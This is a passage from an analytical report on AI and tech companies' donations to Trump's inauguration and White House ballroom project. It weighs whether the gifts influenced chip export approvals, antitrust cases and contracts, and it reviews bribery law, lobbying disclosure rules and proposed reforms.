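3. The Army awarded Salesforce a contract worth up to $5.6 billion through 2035. The Pentagon said there was only one bid.
4. Salesforce committed another $1 million.

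The first two commitments could have influenced the award, but the last could not have unless someone had promised it beforehand. A single bid can be a sign of favouritism, or it can mean that only one company sells what the agency wants. The $5.6 billion is a ceiling, so the Army may spend much less. The most useful missing fact is when the Army began planning the purchase, because a contract of this size usually takes many months to prepare. If planning started well before Benioff's gift, the timing would be much less suspicious.

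### Nvidia and chip sales to China

The case that a gift changed a decision is strongest for Nvidia, because the decision was worth a great deal, Trump made it himself, and the record now includes statements made under oath. The table draws on Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) and on records described in The News International's *US Senator Blumenthal questions Nvidia's $25mn donation to Trump's White House ballroom* (2026).

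| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of its revenue from some chip sales to China |
| October 2025 | The White House asks Nvidia for a ballroom gift, and Nvidia pledges $5 million |
| 31 October | Jensen Huang says that whether Nvidia can sell its newest chips, called Blackwell, in China is up to Trump |
| Early November | Nvidia pledges another $20 million |
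| 21 November | Bloomberg reports that the administration is considering sales of the H200, one generation older than Blackwell |
| 8 December | Trump approves H200 sales to China, with 25% of the revenue going to the government |

The gift came after the August deal and before the H200 approval, so it could not have caused the deal unless Nvidia had already promised it. But the H200 approval came about five weeks after the second pledge, and critics and defenders of Nvidia can therefore both cite accurate dates.

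Huang told two House committees in a closed interview on 1 December 2026 that "someone from the White House contacted someone on my team" and presented options based on what others had given. Nvidia's board chose $25 million, the top option. Huang said it hadn't occurred to him to object that the request was inappropriate, and that there was "no relationship" between the gift and the chip decision. Two days later he told senators that the money was for the "United States ballroom", not Trump's.

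Accounts differ on who made the call. The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026) reports that Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said after the interview that the administration had sought the gift. Novaknown reports that he attributed the request to Trump himself, but the transcript does not support this. NBC News, citing one unnamed source, identified the caller as Trump's fundraiser Meredith O'Rourke, who works outside government. In November, when Democrats were already asking about O'Rourke's fundraising, a spokesperson for her and Trump said that Trump "can't be bought."

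Huang's account fits the protection motive at least as well as it fits an exchange. The White House asked for money from a company whose largest pending request was awaiting the president's decision, and the company paid the top rate. Nvidia could see the risk of refusing without either side mentioning chips. The increase in the pledge from $5 million to $25 million is harder to explain. The board may have learned what Apple and others were giving, or it may have wanted to improve Nvidia's chances as the H200 decision approached.

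Trump also had other reasons to approve the sales. He had just agreed a trade truce with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and the government stood to collect a quarter of the revenue. At that rate, $100 million of H200 sales would bring the Treasury as much as Nvidia's gift. Huang testified that Trump had first asked for 50%. On $1 billion of sales, the difference between 50% and 25% is $250 million, ten times the gift. The gift was small compared with the government's share, but it would have been a bargain for Nvidia if it had even slightly improved the terms.

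AMD gave nothing to the inauguration and is not among the 27 known corporate ballroom donors, yet it got the same 15% terms as Nvidia in August 2025, and Trump said in December that the H200 approach would apply to AMD too. A chipmaker apparently did not have to give to get these terms. This weakens the case against Nvidia's gift but does not settle it, because Nvidia dominates the market and AMD may have benefited from a policy that Trump made with Nvidia in mind.

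Nvidia has called the gift "purely" charitable. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Huang in December 2026 that the sequence "bears every hallmark of a pay-to play scheme". He also asked whether the gift had influenced Trump's help in returning Huang to his job that November, after Huang had resigned amid a national security controversy. Huang's return came more than a year after the gift, and he and Trump had dealt with each other many times by then, so the gift is a weak explanation for Trump's help.

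### Google, Meta and Microsoft in court

The antitrust cases against the other large donors give less support to the claim, mainly because judges made the decisions that mattered most.

| Company | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Google | Gives the inauguration $1 million (January 2025). Justice Department stops asking for a sale of Google's AI holdings (March). Judge declines to order a sale of the Chrome browser (early September). Google settles Trump's YouTube suit, with $22 million for the ballroom (late September). |
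| Meta | Gives the inauguration $1 million (December 2024) and settles Trump's suit for $25 million (January 2025). FTC takes Meta to trial (April). White House names Meta as a ballroom donor (October). Judge rules that Meta has no monopoly in social networking (November). FTC appeals (January 2026). |
| Microsoft | Gives the inauguration $750,000 (January 2025). FTC drops its challenge to Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard (May). White House names Microsoft as a ballroom donor (October). |

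Google's inaugural gift came two months before the Justice Department softened its proposal, so it could have contributed to the change. But the department kept asking the court to make Google sell Chrome, which would have hurt the company far more. The judge rejected that request before Google had agreed to pay anything for the ballroom.

Meta is the clearest case of a donor whose payments did not stop government action against it. It had paid $26 million by the end of January 2025, and the FTC still took it to trial, lost, and appealed. If Meta hoped the money would make the FTC drop the suit, that didn't happen, and it won only because a judge ruled in its favor. *Democrats question tech giants on Trump ballroom donations, antitrust concerns* (2025), from Rep. Dave Min's office, also describes a dispute inside the Justice Department's antitrust division. Roger Alford, a dismissed official,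 accused senior leaders of letting well-connected lobbyists influence decisions, which the department called the "delusional musings of a disgruntled ex". If Alford is right, a company's choice of lobbyist may matter more than its donation to the ballroom.

The FTC dropped its case against Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard, but the case posed little threat to the company by then. The purchase had closed in 2023, and an appeals court had ruled against the FTC earlier in May 2025. Two other antitrust investigations of Microsoft were still on Public Citizen's list a year later.

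A donor that loses a case may still have benefited from its gift, since the government might otherwise have asked for a harsher remedy. ExtremityCare, a medical products company outside the AI industry, had a mixed result. It gave $5 million to Trump's super PAC and contributed to the White House ballroom. The administration delayed a price cap on the company's products in April 2025 but adopted it in October.

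### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, by contrast, has only one recorded gift, $50,000 to the inauguration, and in 2026 the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's immediate reason was a dispute over how it could use Anthropic's models. The company had also irritated the administration by supporting state AI laws. With three possible causes and only one company, nobody can tell how much giving so little contributed, if it contributed at all.

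A better test would be a large donor that refused the same contract terms, or a non-donor that accepted them. Other firms that gave little did not get the same treatment. Trump appointed AMD's chief executive and two Oracle executives to his science council, although neither company had given to the inauguration. Even Anthropic got its new agreement with the General Services Administration in October 2026. The dispute shows how much a firm can lose when it falls out with this government, and other firms may well have drawn conclusions from it about giving, rightly or wrongly.

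### What firms asked for in the AI Action Plan

The White House asked for written advice on its AI Action Plan in February 2025. Sullivan's *Trump Ballroom Donors Poised to Benefit from AI Plan They Helped Shape* reports that Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Palantir were among the respondents by the March deadline. The plan, which had more than 90 actions, appeared in July, eight days before Trump announced the ballroom. The ballroom gifts came too late to shape the plan, so only the inaugural gifts could have done so.

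The firms' main requests had mixed results:

| Request | Made by | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power for data centres | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Adopted, with an executive order on permits |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Google, OpenAI | Not adopted outright; agencies were to weigh a state's AI rules when awarding funds |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Google, OpenAI | Left out |
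| Stronger export controls on chips | Anthropic | Partly adopted, through tighter enforcement |

Anthropic gave a twentieth of what Google gave, and got at least part of what it asked for in both of its requests in the table. Almost everyone in the industry favoured data centre permits, as did the administration, which wanted to outbuild China. Jacob Malcom, a former Interior Department official, told Sullivan that the permit order would benefit large technology firms "immensely". He is probably right, but the order would benefit those firms whether or not they had donated.

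Palantir claimed the most credit, saying it was proud that the substance of "so many of our recommendations" had helped shape the plan. The claim may be exaggerated, since companies like to tell customers and investors that governments listen to them. If it is accurate, it suggests that gifts were not the reason, because Palantir is not on the list of inaugural donors and the ballroom fund did not yet exist. Good contacts and a persuasive submission may have been enough.

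One of the three executive orders that accompanied the plan required agencies to buy only AI systems that meet the administration's standards for "unbiased" output, so donors that sell to the government now have to meet them.

Richard Briffault, a law professor at Columbia, told Sullivan that even without evidence of a specific exchange, there was a "general sense that you're kind of buying favorable treatment". White House spokesman Davis Ingle replied that critics alleging "fake conflicts of interests" would also complain if taxpayers paid for the building.

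### What Congress has asked the donors

Democrats began writing to ballroom donors as soon as the White House had named them. *Letters from Blumenthal to Trump Ballroom Donors* (Blumenthal, 2025) went out first, on 24 October 2025. In early December, Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Dave Min and nine colleagues asked Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia whether antitrust matters had come up in conversations about the gifts. *Letters from Ranking Member Blumenthal to Trump Ballroom Donors* (Blumenthal, 2025) followed on 22 December with a second round of requests for records.

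The letters achieved little. Gioino reported in June 2026 that almost no donor had disclosed an amount or described how the gift came about. When Min's office published its letter, Nvidia had answered with a general statement of support for the country, Microsoft had declined to comment, and Amazon, Apple and Meta had not responded. Democrats, in the minority in both chambers, could not issue subpoenas on their own, so companies risked little by ignoring the letters.

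The first sworn evidence came from an interview of Huang by two Republican committee chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar. The interview was mainly about chips reaching China through intermediaries, but the ballroom also came up. The chairmen published the full transcript three days later (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the committees also questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, about the revenue the administration expected from chip sales and about Nvidia's efforts to negotiate export conditions. Howard Lutnick, who runs the Commerce Department, which handles the export licences, was due to testify next. His family is on the White House's list of ballroom donors.

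The November 2026 elections changed what Democrats can demand. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, they expect to control important investigative committees and with them the power to subpoena. Several have said what they intend to look at:

- Democrats asked O'Rourke about her role in raising more than $800 million for Trump's projects, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Open Probe Into Top Trump Fundraiser* (2026).
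- Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to know whether intelligence contractors' ballroom gifts were tied to contracts or access (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmaker warns intelligence contractors' Trump ballroom donations may be scrutinized*).
- House Oversight Democrats (2026) told Donald Trump Jr. to preserve records about the family's businesses. That inquiry concerns money for the Trumps personally, not gifts to institutions.
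- Blumenthal, who is expected to lead the Senate's investigations subcommittee, has asked Nvidia for its internal messages about the gift, its China sales and any requests from people connected to Trump.

Blumenthal's request is the most promising way to learn about AI firms' motives. The requested messages may show whether anyone mentioned export licences when Nvidia's board chose to give $25 million rather than $5 million. The tobacco industry's internal papers settled similar questions about motive. Determining what Trump would have decided about the H200 without the gift would require the White House's records as well as Nvidia's.

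## What the law forbids, what must be disclosed and what reforms would change

Nvidia's internal messages about its ballroom gift could matter to prosecutors as well as to Congress, because a bribery case depends on what the giver and the official intended, not on whether the gift changed the decision. A company that gives money in exchange for an export licence commits bribery even if officials would have granted the licence anyway. A prosecutor would therefore not need the comparisons between donors and non-donors that researchers lack.

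### Bribery and rewards

The main federal bribery statute, *Bribery of public officials and witnesses* (govinfo), prohibits a company from "corruptly" giving, offering or promising anything of value to a federal official with the intent to influence an official act. An official who seeks or accepts something of value in return for being influenced also commits bribery. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a fine of three times the value of the bribe, or more in some cases.

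Bribery also includes promising an official a payment to "any other person or entity", so a gift to a ballroom fund or a presidential library can be a bribe. Prosecutors have won such a case under related laws that cover state officials. In 2006 a jury convicted Don Siegelman, a former governor of Alabama, of appointing a health executive to a state hospital board in return for $500,000 given to a campaign for a state lottery.

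The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "official act" in 2016. A businessman who wanted university studies of a nutritional supplement had given Virginia's governor, Robert McDonnell, and his wife $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits. McDonnell arranged meetings for him and hosted events. According to Justia's *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the justices unanimously threw out McDonnell's convictions because arranging a meeting, hosting an event or calling another official is not an official act by itself. The official must decide or act on a specific matter, agree to do so, or press another official to do so. The matter must be concrete enough that someone could follow its progress and say when it was finished, which rules out broad aims such as economic development.

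Bribery law therefore mostly doesn't cover access, the benefit that donors most often get. Freedom 250 could offer a reception with Trump for $1 million without selling an official act, but granting an export licence would easily count as one.

A second offence covers gratuities, which are rewards given for an official act without any exchange. The maximum sentence is two years. In *Sun-Diamond* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must link a gratuity to a particular act, so a gift meant only to build goodwill is not a crime. In 2012 the Senate and a House committee approved nearly identical provisions to cover goodwill gifts (Doyle, 2012, *Prosecution of Public Corruption*), but Congress left them out of the final law.

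The gratuity offence also covers only what an official receives personally, with no clause about other people or entities. This leaves a large gap for institutional gifts. A company that gives to a president's building in thanks for a licence, having promised nothing beforehand, probably commits neither bribery nor the gratuity offence.

For state and local officials, the federal law on rewards is looser still. *Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned a truck company that paid the mayor of Portage, Indiana, $13,000 after the city had bought about $1.1 million of its trucks. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the federal law on state and local corruption covers bribes but not later rewards. Some 19 million officials, including those who write state AI laws and approve data centres, are now subject only to state and local rules on such rewards. But "the timing of the agreement is the key, not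 the timing of payment", so a company that agrees to a reward before the official act can still be charged with bribery if it pays afterwards.

### A chipmaker waiting for a licence

Suppose a chipmaker has applied to the Commerce Department for an export licence. The president's fundraiser invites it to help pay for a public building, and the company gives $10 million. A month later the president tells the department to approve the licence. The president is a public official, the money is a thing of value even though a building fund receives it, and pressing the department to grant a particular licence is an official act. The outcome of a bribery case would then depend on the evidence of intent.

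| What the evidence shows | Likely result under federal law |
|---|---|
| The company offered the president the money in return for the licence | Bribery, even if he refused |
| The president asked for the money in return for the licence, and the company agreed | Bribery by both |
| The company hoped for goodwill, and nobody linked the gift to the licence | Probably no crime |
| The gift bought a dinner at which the company argued for the licence | Probably no crime, unless he agreed to help in return for the gift |
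| The company promised the money beforehand and paid after the approval | Bribery |
| The company gave in thanks, with no earlier promise | Probably no crime, because the building fund got the money |

Prosecutors can rely on circumstantial evidence of an exchange, but the standard of proof is uncertain. For campaign donations, they must prove a quid pro quo because donations are a necessary part of American politics, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*. Courts have not clearly settled whether the same requirement applies to gifts to a president's projects. The word "corruptly" has also "bedeviled courts", the lawyer James Pearce said in a Lawfare discussion.

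If the company spoke only to a fundraiser outside government, prosecutors would also have to connect the offer to someone in office. This matters because some donors to the Trump ballroom described dealing with fundraisers. In *Warren, Min Release New Details on Trump Ballroom Donations* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published replies in which Microsoft said it was "contacted by a fundraiser". Amazon said it had discussed "potential giving amounts and the dinner planned for donors" with the fundraising group from August 2025. Amazon's reply connects the money to access, in the form of a dinner, but not to a decision. Comcast denied expecting anything in return. Meta and Nvidia did not answer the question about an exchange, but their silence is weak evidence of one, because lawyers often advise companies to say as little as possible.

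The Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Contributions and the Ethics of Elected Officials* distinguishes bribery from extortion, in which an official uses their position to demand money. A company that pays because it fears punishment might be a victim of extortion. But if a fundraiser asks politely and leaves the threat unstated, the request would be hard to prosecute as either crime.

Charging a president is harder than charging a company. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity for official acts. It said prosecutors in a bribery case could use the public record of a decision and evidence of what the president demanded or accepted, but not his advisers' testimony or private records about the decision itself. Justice Department policy also rules out prosecuting a sitting president, and most federal crimes must be charged within five years. Executives have no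 such immunity, though the president can pardon them.

### Gift rules and the president's exemptions

Ordinary federal staff face much stricter rules. A licensing officer at the Commerce Department generally may not accept anything worth more than $20 on one occasion, or more than $50 in total in a year, from a company with business before the department. Asking the company to donate to a charity of the officer's choice would usually count as accepting a gift indirectly.

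Members of Congress and their staff may accept gifts worth less than $50, up to a total of $100 a year from one source, but not from lobbyists or companies that employ lobbyists. Google therefore cannot normally buy a senator lunch, but it can sponsor a conference where the senator speaks and receives a meal, because the rules exempt large events.

The president may accept almost any personal gift, for reasons of protocol and etiquette, as long as he doesn't use his office to solicit it or take it in return for being influenced. The criminal conflict-of-interest law does not apply to him or the vice president. The president also oversees the officials who would have to enforce the ethics rules against him.

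These rules mostly do not apply to donations for the ballroom, because a gift that the government accepts under a statute does not count as a gift to an official. An agency needs such a statute to keep and spend a donation. Without that requirement, a president could use private money to pay for things Congress had refused to fund. In October 2025 a donor gave $130 million towards troops' pay during a government shutdown, and legal experts told The Washington Times (2026) that using the money had probably violated federal spending law.

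The Park Service has the power to accept gifts. On 13 November 2025 it accepted a donation for the ballroom and passed the money to the White House, according to a court filing described in Public Citizen's *The National Park Service is now a Conduit*. The filing did not include the donor's name or the amount. According to Aprill's *Is it illegal for the president to spend 'patriotic' donations*, the appeals court in the lawsuit over construction found that having private donations did not excuse Trump from getting Congress's authorisation. The Supreme Court let the work continue without deciding that question.

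The Campaign Legal Center describes the Trust for the National Mall as a pass-through that makes ballroom gifts tax-deductible. At the 21% federal corporate rate, deducting a $25 million gift would save a company $5.25 million. But companies can also deduct gifts made directly to the government for public purposes, so they do not need a charity to get the deduction. The charity's more distinctive benefit is that it does not have to publish its donors' names. The tax benefit is also smaller from 2026, when companies can deduct only the part of their charitable giving that exceeds 1% of their taxable income. A very profitable company that gives relatively little therefore gets no deduction.

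### The reports that lobbyists and their employers file

Registered lobbyists and the companies that employ them must report certain gifts twice a year on Form LD-203. The deadlines are 30 January and 30 July, according to the Children's Hospital Association's *LD-203 Disclosure of Events to Honor Cover Officials*. The form covers gifts to inaugural committees, presidential library foundations, and any entity that a senior official "established, financed, maintained, or controlled" or "designated".

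Two watchdogs argue that ballroom gifts fit this description, for different reasons. In *White House ballroom donations should be disclosed on lobbying disclosure reports*, CREW argues that Trump designated the Trust for the National Mall to receive the money. Under Congress's official guidance, a "mere statement of support or solicitation" does not necessarily make a gift reportable without "some further role" by the official. CREW replies that Trump's role went much further, because he chose the architect, took part in fundraising and said he had negotiated the price of the excavation. He also directed YouTube's settlement money to the Trust.

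The Campaign Legal Center argues instead that Trump established and controls the ballroom project. It borrows a test from campaign-finance rules, which looks at who formed an entity, appoints its leaders and raises its money. The facts fit the test well, but a construction project may not be a legal entity. The Trust clearly is one, but it existed long before Trump took office and he does not run it. CREW's argument avoids this difficulty and seems stronger.

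CREW counted at least 23 donors that should have reported, including Nvidia. Only one, the medical company Vantive, had done so by February 2026. In April, the Campaign Legal Center listed 26 employers that had not reported, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir. In August, Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee wrote that only one of the listed donors had disclosed a gift. They probably meant Vantive, which CREW says was not on the White House's list of 37 and became known as a donor through news reports. If so, none of the 37 had complied.

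The companies may sincerely have read the rule differently, but Meta and Comcast had reported earlier gifts to the Trust, so they at least knew how to report them. Campaign for Accountability's *Watchdog Calls on Congress to Clarify Lobbying Disclosure Rules* attributes the inconsistent filings to "widespread confusion — or willful noncompliance". The law firm Skadden gave clients no simple answer in *Potential Compliance Issues Raised by Donations to Various Entities* (2026), advising registered companies to consider whether gifts for the 250th anniversary were reportable, including gifts to American embassies, which often ask companies to support their Fourth of July events.

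Knowingly breaking the rule carries a civil fine of up to $200,000, or 0.8% of a $25 million gift, although a "corrupt" violation can lead to prison. Officials in Congress first warn the company and give it 60 days to respond. They may then refer the case to the US attorney for Washington, Jeanine Pirro, a Trump appointee. CREW notes that punishment is rare and usually falls on repeat offenders.

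Even full compliance with the disclosure rules would have informed the public late. Nvidia made its two ballroom pledges in October and November 2025, and Trump approved its H200 sales to China on 8 December. A report on payments made in those months was not due until 30 January, more than seven weeks after the approval.

### What the Stop Ballroom Bribery Act would change

Senator Warren and four colleagues introduced the *Stop Ballroom Bribery Act* in the U.S. Congress in November 2025. It covers building work and events at the White House and the vice president's residence, as well as monuments to living presidents on public property.

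| Step | Main provision | Effect on a gift like Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The president, his wife and children, and White House staff may not ask for donations | A White House employee could not call the company, but an outside fundraiser might |
| Eligibility | No gifts from companies that have federal contracts, or that have lobbied the executive branch, been in litigation with the government or faced a federal investigation since the president took office | Barred |
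| Vetting | The heads of the Park Service and the Office of Government Ethics, both confirmed by the Senate, must approve each gift | No gifts while either post lacks a confirmed head |
| Disclosure | Officials publish their approval before taking the money; donors report meetings with officials for a year before and after | Public before the money changed hands |
| Access | Donors may not lobby the executive branch for two years | The company could not lobby for its licences |

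The eligibility rule would have the largest effect of these reforms. Every large AI firm that gave to the ballroom lobbies the executive branch, so the rule would bar them all. It would also bar many companies with no particular decision pending. This makes the rule simple to apply but much broader than the problem of quid pro quo.

Executives could still give their own money, as Sam Altman and Tim Cook did for the inauguration, if they declared that they were not acting for the company. Public Citizen's *Ballroom Lobby-Blitz Creates New Favor Seeking Opportunities for Lobbyists* proposes banning lobbyists from raising money for officials' projects, but outside fundraisers who are not lobbyists could still do so.

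The penalties are much heavier than those for failing to file a lobbying report. A company that illegally gave $25 million could face a civil penalty of the same amount and have to hand over any benefit it gained. State attorneys general could sue, so enforcement would not depend entirely on a Justice Department that answers to the president.

The House version was still in committee in June 2026, according to Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation. Democrats may be able to advance the bill in 2027, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The bill does not cover inaugurations or free software for agencies.

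### Caps, wider checks and waiting periods

A cap on inaugural gifts would limit how much companies give but wouldn't stop them from giving, because a company that feared standing out as a non-donor would still have a reason to donate. The Campaign Legal Center's *The Impact of Big Money and Secret Spending on Trump's Second Inauguration* supports the Protecting Our Democracy Act, which would cap individual donations. If every donor had been limited to $50,000, the cap Obama set for individuals in 2009, the fifteen AI-industry donors in the 2025 filing could have given $750,000 in total instead of $12.9 million.

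Current reports name only the immediate giver, so a cap would also need a rule about the original source of the money. Axe Capital, for example, gave Trump's 2025 inaugural committee $250,000 and listed a UPS store as its address. Requiring inaugural committees to report their spending would address the separate risk that they misspend donations. The District of Columbia's attorney general accused Trump's 2017 committee of overpaying for space at Trump-owned properties, and the committee settled the case in 2022.

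The ballroom check missed most conflicts because it concentrated on the Interior Department. A check across all agencies could begin with public databases of contracts, court cases and lobbying reports. Licence applications and many investigations are confidential, so the donor would have to declare those and face a penalty for leaving one out. This would make it harder for officials to say later that they had not known about a conflict. It would stop few gifts, however, if the reviewer worked for the president or earned a fee on the gifts.

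A waiting period would bar a company from giving until some time after its case or application had closed. This delay is reasonable for a firm with one merger under review, but it could amount to a permanent ban for Amazon, which had matters open with six agencies when Trump took office.

Finance offers some evidence that separating payments from decisions works. Banks that underwrite municipal bonds used to donate to the politicians who chose them. In 1994 regulators barred a bank from most such business with a city or state for two years after it or its bond staff made a significant donation to officials there. Butler, Fauver and Mortal (2009), in *Corruption, Political Connections, and Municipal Finance*, found that underwriting fees had been higher in the years when such donations were common. The difference appeared only where officials negotiated with a chosen bank, not where banks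 bid against each other, which points to favouritism as the cause. It also suggests that competition for contracts can limit the value of a gift, though this would not help with export licences, which have no competing bidders.

### Recusal and the companies' own rules

Recusal means that an official with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision. It could apply to anyone who had asked a company for money or whose family, like Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's, had given to the same project as the company. It would work poorly for the president, because nobody above him could take over. If Lutnick stepped aside from chip licences, his deputy would decide, but Trump could still tell the deputy what to do. Requiring the Commerce Department to record every White House contact about a pending licence would interfere less with the president's authority and leave evidence for investigators.

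Companies can also refuse to give. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, declined to give to the ballroom because it might look like "buying favors", The Washington Times reported. His bank had, however, given to the inauguration. Refusing is easier when a company already has a policy of turning down all such requests while it has business with the government, because it can cite the policy to fundraisers.

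Requiring board approval is a weaker safeguard. Nvidia's board considered the ballroom gift and chose the largest option. Shareholders can propose that a company disclose its gifts or stop making them, but votes on these proposals are usually advisory. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold a majority at its parent, Alphabet. Shareholder pressure is more realistic at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, whose shares are widely held.

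### What disclosure did to drug companies' payments

The United States has published drug companies' payments to doctors nationally since 2014, and a few states required reports earlier. The results are mixed.

In *Effect of Physician Payment Disclosure Laws on Prescribing* (2012), Pham-Kanter and two colleagues found little or no shift from brand-name drugs to cheaper generics under early disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia. Patients in those states could not easily look up what their own doctor had received, so the study was a weak test of whether publicity changes prescribing.

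Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) found a larger effect in *Let the Sunshine In*. They compared doctors in Massachusetts, which introduced a disclosure law in 2009, with doctors just across the state's borders. Prescriptions fell in Massachusetts for all three types of drug they studied. This suggested that doctors had begun to watch their own behaviour. But the law also restricted gifts and meals, so disclosure may not explain the whole decline.

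The same researchers also studied the national system and found that payments to doctors for diabetes drugs fell only slightly on average after the records went online. The fall was smaller for the most heavily promoted drugs and for the doctors who had received the most. Disclosure therefore seems to have had the least effect on the payments that companies valued most.

Doctors may also care more about embarrassment than the recipients of institutional gifts do. The White House itself published a list of ballroom donors and held a dinner for them. Disclosure might change donors' behaviour more than the president's, because companies that asked for anonymity presumably expected publicity to harm them in some way.

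Public records make research possible even if they deter no one. The studies of meals and prescriptions needed each doctor's name and the date and value of each payment. Researchers studying ballroom gifts had to wait for a leaked spreadsheet.

### What the tobacco treaty limits

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty goes beyond disclosure. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests, and Article 13 requires them to ban tobacco sponsorship as far as their constitutions allow. More than 180 parties have joined the treaty. The United States signed it in 2004 but never ratified it.

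Under non-binding guidelines adopted in 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and should make those meetings public. No branch of government should accept money, services or help with drafting policy from the industry, except payments due under legal settlements. A similar rule for AI firms would have blocked Nvidia's ballroom gift but possibly not Google's, which was part of a settlement.

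The Philippines adopted such a rule in 2010, when a government order told public employees to avoid unnecessary contact with the tobacco industry and to refuse its gifts. But the order could not remove the industry from the committee that oversees tobacco regulation, because an older law gave it a seat there. It is hard to measure how much Article 5.3 has reduced the industry's influence anywhere, because governments that adopt it tend to raise taxes and restrict smoking at the same time.

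The tobacco treaty's guidelines assume a fundamental conflict between the industry and public health, so governments lose little by avoiding tobacco companies. AI is different because officials testing an advanced model need its developer's cooperation, and many agencies use AI products every day. Limiting contact with AI companies to what is strictly necessary would therefore disrupt government work. Publishing records of meetings and refusing gifts would disrupt it much less, and neither would stop officials from getting technical information.

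### Free speech, lost philanthropy and displaced money

In *McDonnell*, the Supreme Court worried that a broad bribery law would make officials afraid to help constituents. Gift rules are less threatening, because a company that cannot pay for a ballroom can still write to the president or publish its views. Courts have accepted restrictions on campaign donations, which have a stronger claim than gifts to protection as speech. An appeals court upheld the rule for municipal bond dealers in 1995, and in 2015 it unanimously upheld the ban on campaign donations by federal contractors. The two-year lobbying ban in the Stop Ballroom Bribery Act is more vulnerable to legal challenge, because a company that makes a lawful gift would have to give up part of its right to petition the government.

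Strict limits could also deprive the public of some benefits. Private donors have helped create national parks and repair monuments, often while doing business with some part of the government. A rule covering only projects that a president personally promotes would still allow most of these donations. Gifts like Microsoft's cloud credits for academic researchers are harder cases because they serve a public purpose and also build demand for the company's products. For such gifts, a published agreement setting out the terms would protect the public better than a ban.

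The most practical objection is that companies will move their money elsewhere. *The Effect of Tobacco Advertising Bans on Tobacco Consumption* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 2000) compared 22 rich countries and found that broad bans reduced smoking, while partial bans had little or no effect because companies shifted spending to the media still open to them. A ban on corporate gifts to White House projects could similarly send money to the presidential library, a trade group or the president's next inauguration. Separate bills would limit library donations, according to Modern Action, but none of these proposals covers every channel.

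Displacing money into other channels does not always make it harder to trace, however. Money that moved from an anonymous ballroom gift to a super PAC would appear in public reports, and federal contractors could not legally give to a super PAC. But money that moved to a nonprofit that does not name its donors would be harder to trace than Google's $22 million, which appeared in a court filing.
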